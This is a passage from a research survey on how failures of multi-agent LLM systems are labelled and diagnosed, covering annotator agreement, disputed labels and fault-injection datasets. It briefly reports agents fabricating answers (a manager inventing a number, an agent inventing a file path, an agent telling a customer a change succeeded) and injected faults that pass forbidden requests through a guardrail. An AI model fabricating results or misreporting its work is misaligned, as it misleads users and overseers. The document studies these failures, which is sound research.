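The two guesses give such different results for each part because the reviewed trajectories differed in length from the full dataset. Those from GAIA averaged 21 spans, against 8 in the full dataset, and those from SWE-bench averaged 15, against 33. The guesses differ less when the two parts are combined. The reviewers could have changed up to about a fifth of the error labels they saw, which is much less reassuring than one span in twenty.

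The true rate may be lower, since some changes probably added an error to a span that had none. If so, the first annotators missed errors, which is no better for the dataset. The changes were concentrated in categories that require judgment. In the coding trajectories, a third of the changes concerned resource abuse and about a fifth concerned text-only hallucinations. Annotators can recognise a malformed tool call from the error message it produces, but they have to judge when a repeated search becomes wasteful.

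Even an exact revision rate would probably understate disagreement. A reviewer who sees a plausible label has little reason to replace it, even if they might have chosen a different one when labeling the log from scratch. Reviewers are also more likely to notice a wrong label than a missing one, because finding a missing one requires reading the whole trajectory as carefully as the first annotator did.

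For *Failure as a Process*, two people separately annotated all 1,184 failed trajectories, and κ ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. This design is stronger than TRAIL's review and covers far more runs than the MAST study. However, both people started from the same draft by the language model Claude Opus 4.6, so some of their agreement may come from keeping what it contained.

### Disputed labels in TRAIL

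Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) re-examined TRAIL's labels in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* and found problems with where annotators placed errors, which categories they chose and how they justified their labels. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which develops software for evaluating agents, and they scored that software against TRAIL, so they had an interest in finding fault with labels it did not match. But they identify the trajectories in their examples, and TRAIL is public, so anyone can check the logs.

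In their first example, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators put the formatting error on the tool call, where the failure appeared, at steps 4 and 5, but on the model call that wrote the bad arguments at steps 6 and 7. Either choice is reasonable, but a method that consistently followed one rule would be marked wrong at two of the four steps. Some localization errors on TRAIL therefore only reflect a different convention about where to put the label.

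In the second example, two categories overlap. TRAIL defines goal deviation as a system deviating from its task or subtask, and instruction non-compliance as failing to perform the given task and doing something else instead. In one span, an agent skipped a planned search and answered from its own knowledge. The annotators gave that span both labels, one with high impact and the other with medium, so one piece of behaviour can count as two of the 841 errors.

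The published examples contain a similar case that Madvil and colleagues do not discuss. When an agent exceeded its 500-character limit on printed text, the annotators labelled the error a context handling failure in one run and instruction non-compliance in another. Either label can be argued for, since too much output can fill up the agent's context and also breaks an explicit instruction. But a method that learned from one of these labels would lose points when scored against the other.

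The third example is the most serious because the label seems simply wrong. An annotator marked a web search as resource abuse, writing that the agent had repeated the same call and passed an empty string as an argument. According to Madvil and colleagues, the log contains two searches with different, meaningful queries. The first was too specific, and the tool recommended a broader one. The agent followed this advice and the second search returned nine results, so the annotator had marked a successful recovery as an error. The justification reads much like a description of the malformed scrolling calls in the first example, so the annotator may have attached it to the wrong span.

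Madvil and colleagues call these problems systematic and give examples that prove they exist, but they do not count the wrong labels, so readers cannot derive an error rate. The only relevant count they give is of 44 trajectories that humans rated at least 3.5 out of 5 overall despite labelled errors. Three of these had a perfect 5, and in one of the three, the only error they show is a missing formatting tag in a plan. The error labels on these 44 trajectories may well be correct, since a successful run can still contain errors.

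Other critics say that TRAIL has too few labels. Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCompass*, ran their company's debugging system on the dataset and reviewed the errors it reported that were missing from the human labels. They found that "a significant portion" were real, but they give no number. In their best example, a search agent reported that it had failed, and the manager agent then made up a numerical answer. They say the human label mentions only the irrelevant search result. If so, the annotators missed the more harmful error.

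Some of Kartik and colleagues' other examples are less convincing. They treat printing 1,000 characters of a file instead of 500 as a data exposure risk, which seems exaggerated. They also fault the annotators for not labelling a lack of self-correction, although TRAIL has no category with that name. A label can be missing because the annotator overlooked something or because the codebook did not include it, and they do not distinguish between the two.

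The critics' own results also suggest that TRAIL's labels are far from random. When Madvil and colleagues' software flagged a span, the human annotators had marked an error there 82% of the time on GAIA and 86% on SWE-bench, compared with an expected 39% and 19% for spans chosen at random. When the category had to match too, the rates fell to 62% and 64%. Part of that drop comes from translating the software's output into TRAIL's categories, but we would also expect a drop if annotators were better at noticing errors than at choosing between overlapping categories.

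### How many failures MAST can express

A codebook can also be too narrow. The reader's mistake at step 3 of the payment run has no obvious label in MAST, because none of the 14 modes covers misreading a document. An annotator using MAST would record the checker's faulty verification but might leave out the error the checker should have caught. In TRAIL, the misreading would count as misinterpretation of tool output.

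Li and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had collected 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, where developers report and discuss software problems, and 397 from research papers. They sorted the episodes into their 65 types and looked for a MAST counterpart for each type. About 63% of the GitHub episodes and 67% of those from papers belonged to types with no MAST counterpart.

They also read 50 randomly chosen episodes and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them (78%). The comparison by type had put 33 of the same 50 (66%) outside MAST. The two methods agreed on only 36 episodes. These totals imply that both methods placed 29 episodes outside MAST and seven inside it, which gives a κ of about 0.32. Both methods put most of these failures outside MAST, but they often disagree about which ones, so both percentages should be treated as rough estimates.

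Much of the gap is a matter of scope. Li and colleagues attribute 568 of the GitHub episodes to conditions outside the agent, such as an unavailable online service. Cemri and colleagues designed MAST for failures within multi-agent systems, so it reasonably has no mode for a server outage. But scope does not explain the whole gap. If 63% of the 1,196 episodes have no counterpart in MAST, that is about 753 episodes. Even if these include all 568 external failures, about 185 remain, or 29% of the episodes in which an agent was at least partly responsible. Many of these probably involve tool misuse, such as passing the wrong arguments, because it is the most common agent-side type in the GitHub data, with 178 episodes, and MAST has no mode for it.

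The percentages also depend on where the failures came from. Developers are more likely to open a public issue when a tool call crashes than when an agent plans badly, and many of the systems had only one agent, so several MAST modes could not have occurred in them. Li and colleagues caution that their counts do not show how common each failure is in practice, and that they compared which failures each list can describe, not which list is better for diagnosis. All 14 MAST modes correspond to something in their taxonomy, and MAST makes finer distinctions between coordination failures.

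When they froze their own list and applied it to 12 later studies, 68 of 69 new failure records fitted an existing type. However, the list includes general codes for failures whose details are unclear, which make it easier to fit a record. A longer list also gives annotators more boundaries between types to disagree about, and the κ of 0.65 on GitHub failures is just below the 0.67 minimum for tentative conclusions under the stricter convention.

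TRAIL has categories for some external failures that MAST omits, including rate limits and authentication errors. But system execution errors are rare in TRAIL's trajectories, so the human labels include few examples for testing whether a person or model can recognise them.

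## Expert labels for the responsible agent and step

An expert who labels the responsible agent and the decisive step has to pick one event out of a whole run, whereas annotators who use MAST or TRAIL can record several problems. In failure attribution, two people who notice the same mistakes can still give different labels because they may disagree about which mistake mattered most.

### How the Who&When experts chose

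Three experts labelled Who&When, each reading a share of the 184 logs. They discussed as a group only the labels that one of them had flagged as doubtful. Most labels therefore came from one expert, and the other two saw them only in the final cross-check. Like TRAIL's review, this cross-check probably understates disagreement.

Because the experts divided the logs among themselves, there is no agreement rate for the whole dataset. *DoVer*, which proposes debugging agents by intervening in their runs, cites an average initial disagreement of about 20% from the Who&When paper. That figure can only apply to logs that more than one expert judged.

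*DoVer* also reproduces a short version of the experts' guidance. Under this guidance, an expert first chooses the responsible agent. If several agents made mistakes, the expert picks the one with the most serious mistake, and if no agent made an obvious mistake, the expert still picks one. The expert then labels that agent's first mistake. The guidance includes the instruction "Allow for some subjectivity, but be prepared to give your reasons."

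This procedure differs from the published definition, which selects the earliest decisive error by any agent. In the payment run, the correct label under that definition is step 3, where the reader misread the total. An expert who thinks the checker's approval was the worse mistake, because checking was its only job, would instead name the checker and label step 5. If the reader had opened the wrong invoice at step 2 and then corrected itself, an expert who blamed the reader and followed the guidance literally would label step 2.

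The experts only read the logs, so they also had to imagine how each run would have gone after a correct action. This is easy for the payment run, because a correct total would almost certainly have led to a correct transfer. It is much harder when an agent spends 90 steps on a website, because the log does not show what would have appeared after a different click.

### A second reading of 29 Who&When labels

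*DoVer* reports a second review of 29 Who&When runs on GAIA questions. The reviewers considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In seven of these runs, they found no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the agents made several separate attempts, each with its own possible decisive error. In five, responsibility was hard to divide between a coordinating agent and the agent it instructed. Some runs had more than one of these problems. Overall, about a quarter of the 29 labels looked wrong, and another quarter looked like one of several defensible choices.

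One run shows how both the attempt and the agent responsible for a failure can be disputed. The agents had to find information on a website and made four attempts. Who&When places the error at step 32, in the first attempt, where the web-browsing agent did not scroll straight to the bottom of the page as instructed. The reviewers accepted this as a possible error. But in the second attempt, the coordinator told the same agent to click a control that did not exist, and the agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Both agents were at fault there, and neither mistake resulted from the scrolling.

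Five of the seven labels where the reviewers saw no clear error are on step 3 or 4. The earliest-error rule may explain some of them. An expert who believes a better opening search would have led to the answer can label the opening search as the error, even if it was reasonable.

In some runs, the agents may not have caused the failure. For one run, the reviewers noted only that they found no obvious error at step 4, the labelled step, and that the language-model service returned a content-filter error at step 24. A better action at step 4 might not have prevented that error, but the guidance required the experts to name an agent. The reviewers' notes on at least five other runs mention the same kind of error, usually as the last event. In another run, labelled at step 24, the agents had nearly solved the task when they reached the limit on rounds at step 129.

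Language models also matched the uncertain labels less often than the certain ones. GPT-4o chose the labelled step in 44% of attempts on the 15 certain cases and 24% on the 14 uncertain ones, while GPT-5 did so in 53% and 7%. This could be because many of the uncertain labels were wrong or because those runs were harder. A sentence in the paper's appendix reverses the result, which looks like a slip but calls for some caution.

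The second reading also has weaknesses. The reviewers began to doubt the labels while comparing them with model outputs, so they may have been more suspicious of labels that the models missed. They were also arguing for a method that tests labels by re-running trajectories instead of reading them. Still, others can check their notes, which refer to specific steps in a public dataset.

### Marking every failure before choosing one

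Barke and colleagues used a more structured procedure for the 115 failed runs in AgentRx. Of these, 29 came from τ-bench, a benchmark of retail customer-service tasks, and 42 from Flash, a system that troubleshoots incidents in running software services. The other 44 came from Who&When and are runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks.

The annotators went through each run twice. In the first pass, they marked every step at which the agent failed to make progress towards a correct outcome, including failures it later recovered from, and wrote a short description and a reason for each. In the second pass, they worked backwards from the end of the run to find the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered. The marked failures stay in the dataset, so a reader who disagrees with the final choice can see the other failures the annotators noticed.

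This matters most for the Magentic-One runs, where the annotators marked 295 failures, or nearly seven per run. They marked 52 in the Flash runs and 39 in the τ-bench runs, little more than one per run, so there was often only one failure to choose from.

AgentRx and Who&When share 44 runs but label the same step in only 16 of them (36%). Their definitions differ, so this figure does not measure how reliably people apply either one. When scoring an automatic method, however, the correct answer depends on the choice of dataset in the other 28 runs. Barke and colleagues compared their method with Who&When's on only the 16 runs where the labels matched, which avoids favouring either definition but probably leaves the clearer cases.

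One of the other 28 is the document-comparison run where Who&When places the failure at step 3 and AgentRx places it at step 33. The reviewers in *DoVer* seem to have examined the same run and gave a third account. They found no obvious error at step 3 and a possible one at step 24, when an agent could not open a downloaded PDF. They also found a shared failure at steps 30 to 32, when the coordinator asked for a paper that nobody had downloaded and the file-reading agent invented a path for it.

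The description of AgentRx's annotation reports that the annotators discussed and refined the failure categories, but not how often two of them independently chose the same step. Other datasets report this figure.

### What happens when annotators work separately

For LongRCA Bench, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science read the complete log and the official test result, with neutral summaries from a language model to help them navigate the log. Pairs of students agreed on the responsible agent about two thirds of the time, but on the exact step only about 40%.

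Zhang, Feng and colleagues also split these pairs by whether the annotators blamed the same agent. When they blamed the same agent, they chose the same step 59% of the time, but in 24% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. When they blamed different agents, they almost never chose the same step, and their choices were typically 42 steps apart.

Qi and colleagues report much higher agreement for TrajErrBench, their dataset of 486 failed runs. Three people from a pool of 20 labelled each run, and the researchers kept a label if at least two of the three agreed. For the 400 runs from τ²-Bench, in which agents handled airline and retail requests from a simulated customer, pairs of annotators chose the same step in 91.2% of comparisons, and Fleiss' κ was 0.91. For long coding runs from SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 66.7% and 0.67.

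The coding figures exclude the hardest runs. The annotators labelled 110 runs, but the researchers dropped the 24 on which no two annotators chose the same step and calculated agreement on the other 86. On each of these, at least one of the three pairs of annotators agreed, so agreement could not fall below 33%. Counting the dropped runs as zero agreement lowers the rate from 66.7% to about 52%. The 66.7% also implies that the annotators were unanimous on about half of the 86 runs and split two to one on the rest, so only about 43 of the original 110 runs had a unanimous label.

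Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, had three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds label 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems in the SymFail dataset. For each run, the annotators looked through a graph of recorded events for the earliest node (roughly a step) with an error that someone could act on and that the log connected to the failure. All three chose the same node in 396 runs (73.9%), and exactly two did in another 118, so pairs of annotators agreed about 81% of the time.

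These annotators found it harder to agree on what had gone wrong than on where. They could assign any combination of four categories, and all three chose the same combination in only 52% of runs (κ = 0.574). They agreed least on the category for repeated or stalled progress (κ = 0.374). TRAIL's reviewers had a similar problem with resource abuse.

| Dataset | Runs compared | Annotators | Pairs choosing the same step |
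|---|---|---|---|
| LongRCA Bench | 294 | 22 graduate students | 40.3% |
| TrajErrBench, coding | 110 | Three per run, from a pool of 20 | About 52% |
| SymFail | 536 | Three with software-engineering backgrounds | About 81% |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | 400 | Three per run, from a pool of 20 | 91.2% |

People can agree very closely when the question is coarser. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang had people judge whether a coding agent failed a benchmark task because of its own limitations or because the task was defective, such as having an ambiguous specification or an unreliable test. Agreement reached a κ of 0.929. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a κ above 0.84 on 158 cases from two benchmarks. An annotator can answer this question without choosing between the agent's mistakes. Asking it before looking for a decisive step would also be useful,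 since it could identify runs that a content filter interrupted, like those in Who&When.

### Why the figures differ so much

Run length may explain the differences in agreement. TrajErrBench used the same procedure for both of its parts, but agreement was far lower on the coding runs, which average 120 steps, than on the customer-service runs, which average 29. Half of the LongRCA runs have more than 145 steps. Two people choosing at random would agree about 3% of the time on 29 steps and 1% on 120, which is too small a difference to account for the gap. A more likely reason is that long runs contain more mistakes that could plausibly have been decisive.

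SymFail fits this explanation. When Luan and colleagues later replayed the runs up to the labelled node, they reused 6,159 earlier nodes in 1,608 replays, or fewer than four per replay on average. The labelled node therefore tended to come very early, leaving few earlier nodes that could have been labelled instead. But the datasets also differ in their tasks. A customer-service agent typically fails by making a wrong database entry, which an annotator can trace back to a decision, while a bad design choice in a coding run may have no clear origin.

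The annotators also had different amounts of help. Those who labelled TrajErrBench saw which database conditions the agent had failed to meet or which software tests had failed. They also saw the steps that three language models had proposed, and people who choose from the same short list will agree more often than people who work without one. Qi and colleagues point out that no single model determined the final labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them most often on the customer-service runs (76.8%), and GPT-5.4 did on the coding runs (55.8%). But annotators could follow one model on one run and another on the next, so the share of final labels that matched any of the three suggestions would be more informative.

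The pilot study by Qi and colleagues suggests that this help made a difference. Three undergraduates marked every error in 50 runs from other benchmarks. Their κ was 0.538 on whether a step contained an error, and 0.378 on whether an error was later repaired, persisted or did no harm. The TrajErrBench annotators had to make the same two judgments to find the critical step, since they excluded repaired errors. The low agreement on what happened to errors also weakens the finding that agents repaired 61.9% of their non-critical errors. The researchers say they kept only unanimous judgments, but their counts include all 331 non-critical errors, which is hard to reconcile with a κ of 0.378.

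Practice may also improve agreement beyond what clear rules achieve alone. Before the main work on LongRCA Bench, the students labelled 100 runs to learn how to navigate long logs and record evidence. Pairs chose the same step 24.7% of the time in this stage and 40.3% later, under the same definition and decision rules. The two stages used different runs, so some of the increase may come from easier material.

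It is hard to tell how much expertise matters, because none of these studies had experts and less experienced annotators label the same runs separately. LongRCA Bench used students and had the lowest agreement, but it also had very long runs and gave annotators no suggested answers. Domain knowledge probably helps more with recognising a wrong line of code than with deciding whether a coordinator or a checker is to blame.

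### Why κ on step numbers is misleading

The κ values make some of these comparisons harder. For the customer-service runs in TrajErrBench, agreement on the step was 91.2% and κ was 0.91, so correcting for chance removed almost nothing. The annotators also classified what each error contradicted, such as the task instructions or an earlier observation. They agreed on this category in 68.9% of comparisons, and κ was only 0.41. Agreement was lower for the category than for the step by both measures, but κ makes the gap look more than twice as large as the percentages do.

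Switching from percent agreement to κ can even reverse which label looks more reliable. In SymFail, pairs of annotators agreed on the main category of failure 90% of the time, more often than they agreed on the node, but κ for the main category is only 0.62. If κ for the node were calculated the way Qi and colleagues calculated it for the step, it would probably be close to 0.8, and the node would look more reliable. Luan and colleagues avoid this reversal by reporting only percentages for the node.

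The coding figures for TrajErrBench are also slightly inconsistent. The more precise κ is 0.674 and the raw agreement is 0.667, but κ cannot exceed raw agreement. Either one of the figures is slightly off or they were calculated on slightly different data.

The κ of 0.929 in *Verifying the Verifiers* and the 0.91 for customer-service steps do not show similar reliability, because only the first is corrected much for chance. Percentages are better for comparing agreement on steps, ideally reported with the run lengths and the number of discarded runs.

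### What votes and adjudicators change

A majority vote protects a dataset from one annotator's oversight. If one of three annotators misses a sentence near the start of a long log, the other two can outvote them. In SymFail, at least two annotators chose the same node in 96% of runs, so a vote would have given nearly every run a label.

After the vote, though, a two-to-one label looks the same as a unanimous one. About half of the coding labels in TrajErrBench had a dissenting annotator. Dropping runs without a majority makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the runs on which people most needed help. Accuracy measured on the remaining runs is therefore likely to overstate accuracy on new failures.

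Luan and colleagues had a fourth annotator review each run together with its three initial labels, instead of taking a vote. The fourth annotator could change anything. A label here means the whole answer, including all categories and the node.

| Initial labels | Runs | What the fourth annotator did |
|---|---|---|
| All three identical | 210 | Kept 187, changed 23 |
| Two against one | 214 | Kept the majority's in 124, the minority's in 48 and neither in 42 |
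| All different | 112 | Kept one of the three in 77, wrote a new one in 35 |

The fourth annotator overruled the majority in 90 of the 214 split cases (42%), and 100 of the 536 final labels match none of the labels the first three annotators proposed. Many of these changes were to categories, especially repeated or stalled progress, and the table does not show how often the node changed. The changes may well have corrected real mistakes, but nobody repeated the fourth annotator's work, so we cannot tell how many of them another reviewer would have made. The agreement figures apply only to the initial labels.

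LongRCA Bench handled disagreement similarly, with two experts settling disputed cases. But 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main stage had only one complete label, so the experts had no disagreements to settle in those runs. If those runs were like the ones with two or more labels, a second annotator would have chosen a different step in about 60% of them, or roughly 450 runs. The researchers re-examined every run at the end and removed 60 of 1,200 for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence, but this kind of review probably misses many such disagreements.

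### Scoring a method against disputed labels

Most papers score an automatic method by how often it names exactly the labelled step, which treats every label as correct. The agreement figures put a limit on how often that can be true of one annotator's labels. Suppose that each run has one correct step, that an annotator finds it with average probability p, and that two annotators are at least as likely to be right together as they would be if their errors were unrelated. They are then both right at least p² of the time. Since two people who are both right must agree, their agreement rate A cannot be lower than this:

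p² ≤ A, so p ≤ √A

For LongRCA Bench, A is 0.403, so a single annotator picks the correct step at most 63% of the time on average. A perfect method would score no more than 63% against such labels. For the customer-service runs in TrajErrBench, the limit is about 95%. The true accuracy could be lower in both cases, because annotators who make the same mistake also agree. Expert-reviewed labels should be more accurate, but nobody has measured by how much.

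If some runs have more than one acceptable step, the annotators may have been right more often than the formula allows. Exact matching would still be flawed, because it would give no credit to a method that chose an acceptable step other than the labeled one.

The human agreement rate is therefore a better point of comparison than 100%. Zhang, Feng and colleagues scored six methods on the 294 runs that had several human labels, each time choosing one annotator's label per run at random. Their own method, the best of the six, matched that label 23.5% of the time on average, while another annotator would have matched it about 40% of the time. The method is still clearly worse than a person, but the gap is much smaller than a comparison with 100% would imply.

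A ranking of methods can be reliable even when the labels are not. In 10,000 repetitions of this test, the same method always came first on exact steps, and the order of all six methods stayed the same in 98% of repetitions. When the scoring allowed an error of up to five steps, the full order stayed the same in only 72%, although the leader almost never changed. On exact steps, the leading method was ahead by an average of nearly six percentage points. Methods only a point or two apart could easily change places if other people had written the labels.

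A method may also have less information than the annotators. GPT-5.4's suggestions for TrajErrBench matched 55.8% of the final coding labels when it had the failing tests and the task specification. When it had only the log and the fact that the run had failed, it matched 10.5%. The annotators had seen the suggestions, so some of the difference may come from the suggestions influencing their labels. But the extra information probably mattered too, and if so, a low score partly reflects the information a method lacked.

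Researchers can avoid some of these problems by publishing every annotator's original label, as Luan and colleagues do. Others can then score a method separately on unanimous and disputed runs, or give partial credit for a step that only one annotator chose. The dataset by In and colleagues already ranks steps by how many experts marked them. Without partial credit, a method that always agreed with the dissenting annotator would score zero on about half of TrajErrBench's coding runs, even though a trained person had made the same choice each time.

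## Labels made by injecting faults

In fault injection, researchers put an error into a run that succeeded, so they don't have to search for it. Experts who label a failed run have to find the error, and they often disagree about which error it was.

Suppose the team in the payment run had read the invoice correctly and paid the correct amount, 1,250 euros. To turn this success into a labelled failure, a researcher replays steps 1 and 2, replaces the reader's message at step 3 with one that gives the total as 1,520, and lets the agents continue. If the checker approves the figure and the team pays 1,520 euros, the researcher adds the run to the dataset with the label "step 3, reader". If the checker catches the mistake and the team pays the correct amount, the researcher discards the run and tries a different change.

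Injecting faults fits the Who&When definition of the decisive step well. The original run already shows what happens with a correct action at the labelled step, so nobody has to imagine it.

### Where researchers put the fault

In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the faults. They drew up several plans for each successful run. Each plan named one or more agents and assigned each of them one or more of the 14 MAST failure modes. When a named agent's turn came, the model altered that agent's input or replaced its output. For example, it might add an infinite loop in a coding task or a plausible but wrong calculation in a maths task. The method produced 9,533 failures from six multi-agent systems and six benchmarks. The plan is used as the label, so the label names agents and failure modes but does not specify a step.

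In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took successful runs and corrupted the action at one randomly chosen step at a time. They stopped at the first change that made the run fail, so each successful run yielded at most one labelled failure. These failures are part of a dataset of more than 2,000 trajectories, and the rest come from repairing failed runs.

The largest of these datasets is *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), with 12,326 failures on tasks from 26 benchmarks. *Who&When Pro* replayed each successful run exactly up to a given point and then injected the failure. The labels cover the agent, the step and the failure mode, but the agent label is not always informative. *DeFA* selected 300 of the text trajectories and could score the responsible agent on only 89, because *Who&When Pro*'s own rules exclude several of the frameworks.

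A fault also has to suit the run. It makes little sense to have an agent withhold information if it has none to share. For AgentErrata, a dataset described in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), the researchers injected a given kind of failure only after a language model had judged the trajectory suitable for it.

All these faults look like mistakes by an agent. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead injects faults around the agents. Interceptors between the agents and whatever they call can make a tool fail, respond late or return corrupted data, send a delegated task to the wrong agent, or let a forbidden request past a guardrail. The paper's benchmark, AgentChaosBench, tests whether a method can diagnose these faults from telemetry, the record of timing, status and content that monitoring software keeps. It has 250 faulty runs, covering five systems, ten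 kinds of fault and five task inputs, and each is paired with a run of the same input without the fault.

| Dataset | What the researchers alter | Which runs they keep | What the label names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | An agent's input or output | Those that fail | Agents and MAST failure modes |
| AgenTracer, injected part | One action at a random step | The first failure from each original run | Agent and step |
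| Who&When Pro | The run after an exactly replayed beginning | Those that fail | Agent, step and failure mode |
| AgentChaosBench | A tool, model, guardrail or delegation | All | Fault type and location |

### What is true by construction

A label made by injecting a fault can be wrong even though the researchers know what they altered. The label implies that the alteration was an error of the intended kind, that it caused the failure and that no earlier error did, and any of these claims can be false. Kong and colleagues nevertheless describe their labels as "known by construction", and Zhang, Wang and colleagues write that the altered step is the decisive error "by definition".

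Even the location of an injected fault can be ambiguous. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge et al., 2026) injected faults into a coding agent's successful runs and asked a language model to find them. Two types of fault ended the run early or deleted a decisive edit, which left no faulty step to identify. The model named the message right after the gap in all 169 runs that ended early and in 75 of the 90 runs with a deleted edit, but exact matching counted all these answers as wrong. They make up about 244 of the roughly 276 answers that missed by a single step. Another type of fault duplicated a retry, so the same call appeared several times. The model never matched the labelled step exactly in the 244 runs with this fault, but it is hard to see why one copy would be more at fault than the others.

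The kind of error is less certain than the location. In Aegis, the label comes from the plan, and the only check on a run is that the task fails. If the model was told to make an agent withhold information but wrote a wrong calculation instead, the run would still carry the label for withholding information. Kong and colleagues had to refine the labels afterwards for systems such as DyLAN, in which the interactions between agents change during the run. This suggests that what happened could differ from the plan. When a plan names two agents, the label includes both, although one agent's error might have been enough to make the task fail.

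Whether the altered step is the earliest decisive error depends on how one reads the definition. The original run may contain a mistake that the agents repaired, such as a wrong folder that the planner named at step 1 and corrected at step 2. If we assume that everything goes right after we correct a step, correcting step 1 would also give a success, and step 1 comes before the misreading injected at step 3. The label on step 3 is correct only if the injected fault stays in place when we correct some other step. Under TraceElephant's rule about roles, the label would go to the checker at step 5, regardless of how the misreading got into the run. *DeFA* notes that some trajectories in *Who&When Pro* have several acceptable answers.

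### Which faults make a run fail

Wang, Ge and colleagues measured how often an injected fault changes the outcome. They took 297 runs in which a coding agent had fixed a real software issue, and replayed each one without changes to confirm that it still succeeded. They then injected 3,868 faults of 15 kinds, one at a time. Only 35.7% of the injections caused a failure.

The failure rate varied widely by kind of fault. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits caused between 44% and 50% of runs to fail, while faults in the agent's context caused only 6.7% to fail. Individual faults ranged from truncating the context, which caused failure 0.4% of the time, to duplicating a retry loop, which caused it 99.2% of the time.

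Keeping only the failures therefore changes the mix of faults. Of the 1,354 failed runs that the language model diagnosed, 244 had the duplicated retry. At a failure rate of 99.2%, producing those failures takes about 246 injections, so this fault accounts for about 6% of the injections but 18% of the failures. The same number of truncated contexts would produce a single failure. Counting the labels in such a dataset would show a developer which faults are most likely to make a run fail, which has little to do with how often agents commit them.

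Which faults pass the filter also depends on the agents' skill. A team with a careful checker recovers from most misreadings, so only those that are hard to catch remain in the dataset. A team with a careless checker also contributes ordinary misreadings. Aegis and AgenTracer pool failures from several systems, so their datasets mix the two kinds.

Fault injection also limits which tasks are included, because it needs a successful run to start from. The agents in Aegis all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the dataset contains only tasks that this fairly weak model could solve. Many natural failures happen on tasks that were too hard for the agents from the start, and these may go wrong in ways that altering a single step can't reproduce.

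AgentChaosBench does not filter runs by whether they failed. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared each faulty run with its fault-free counterpart to check that the fault had left the expected signal in the log, such as at least three identical calls for a loop. When the signal was missing, they repaired the injection software instead of dropping the case. The labels record what the researchers injected, but the task may still have succeeded, because a fault such as a tool answering 15 seconds late might not affect the result.

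A real fault can also be nearly invisible. When the researchers delayed a message between agents by 15 seconds, the measured time ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer than in the fault-free run, because the receiving agent's own working time varied so much. Other faults are defined by comparison with the fault-free run, such as a call that reaches a different tool, and a reader with only the faulty log may be unable to tell which tool was right. DeepSeek V4 Pro named the correct fault type in 24.8% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten types. Giving the models the fault-free run as well raised detection of oversized responses by up to 55 percentage points, but it did not help them find bypassed guardrails.

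### Failures that the fault did not cause

Kong and colleagues fixed the random seed and set the agents' temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word. They argue that these settings ensure "any subsequent failure is a direct result of our intervention". But hosted language models can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, because of small numerical differences in how the servers process requests. If the software regenerates the whole run, the part before the fault may already differ from the successful original.

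Replaying the beginning exactly, as *Who&When Pro* does, removes this problem for the steps before the fault, but not for the steps after it, because the agents have to respond to the altered step. In the payment run, the checker might catch the injected misreading and have it corrected, and the payments agent might then type the wrong account number. The filter would keep this run because it failed, and the label would give the misreading as the cause even though it had already been corrected.

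How often this happens depends on how reliable the agents are without the fault. Let q be the chance that they fail when they continue from the original action, and p the chance that they fail after the fault. If the fault never rescues a run that would otherwise have failed, the share of kept failures that the fault actually caused is:

(p − q) / p

Suppose q is 5%. If half of the runs with a given fault fail, 90% of the labels are right about the cause. If only 6.7% fail, as with the context faults in VERSE, about a quarter of the labels are right. Mild faults therefore produce the fewest labels and the least trustworthy ones.

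Trying several alterations makes this worse. If a researcher makes five harmless changes to a run, one at a time, and the agents fail 5% of the time regardless, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The procedure in *AgenTracer* would then label the altered step as decisive. To correct for this, the researcher can continue from the unaltered step several times and measure how often the agents fail anyway. One success from the unaltered step is a weak check, because agents that fail 20% of the time would still pass it four times out of five.

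Very few runs in VERSE seem to have failed by chance. Chance failures should have been equally common after every type of fault, and only 0.4% of the runs with a truncated context failed. This is probably because the software executes the recorded commands again in order, and the agent takes over only after the last of them. The agent therefore had little opportunity to make new mistakes, but also little opportunity to notice a fault and repair it. The replay may also explain why the context faults looked so harmless, since a recorded command does not depend on what the agent remembers. With a live agent, some of these failure rates could be much higher or lower.

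After injecting a fault, researchers can let the agents continue freely, which is realistic, but the run may then fail for another reason. Holding the later steps fixed makes the cause clearer but the failure less like one that a working system would produce.

### Whether the agent could have known better

When the fault is in a tool's response, a location label doesn't show whether any agent did something wrong. An agent that accepts a false response may have had no reason to doubt it, or it may have ignored clear evidence that the response was false.

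*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases in simulated airline and retail customer service. In one of its four faults, the agent asks a tool to change a flight reservation, and the tool reports success but changes nothing. The agent can discover this by rereading the reservation. For each run, *SSCBench* recorded whether the agent saw the contrary evidence before it first used the false information, only afterwards, or never. It used only cases in which the agent could have found the evidence in time, and only tasks that the same model had solved without the fault.

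| Model | Runs | Evidence before first use | Only afterwards | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All models | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs that relied on the false report | 101 | 17 | 27 | 57 |

The agent relied on the false report in all 84 runs in which it had not yet seen the evidence, and in 17 of the 57 runs in which it had. For example, it told the customer that the flight had changed. An injected label would point to the same tool response in all 101 cases. But in the 17, the agent also made a clear mistake of its own, while in the 57 without any evidence, at most it failed to check.

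These counts do not prove that seeing the evidence made the difference, since a model that checks more may also be better at using what it finds. A second experiment supports this explanation more directly. When the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 to 0 out of 115, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to 115.

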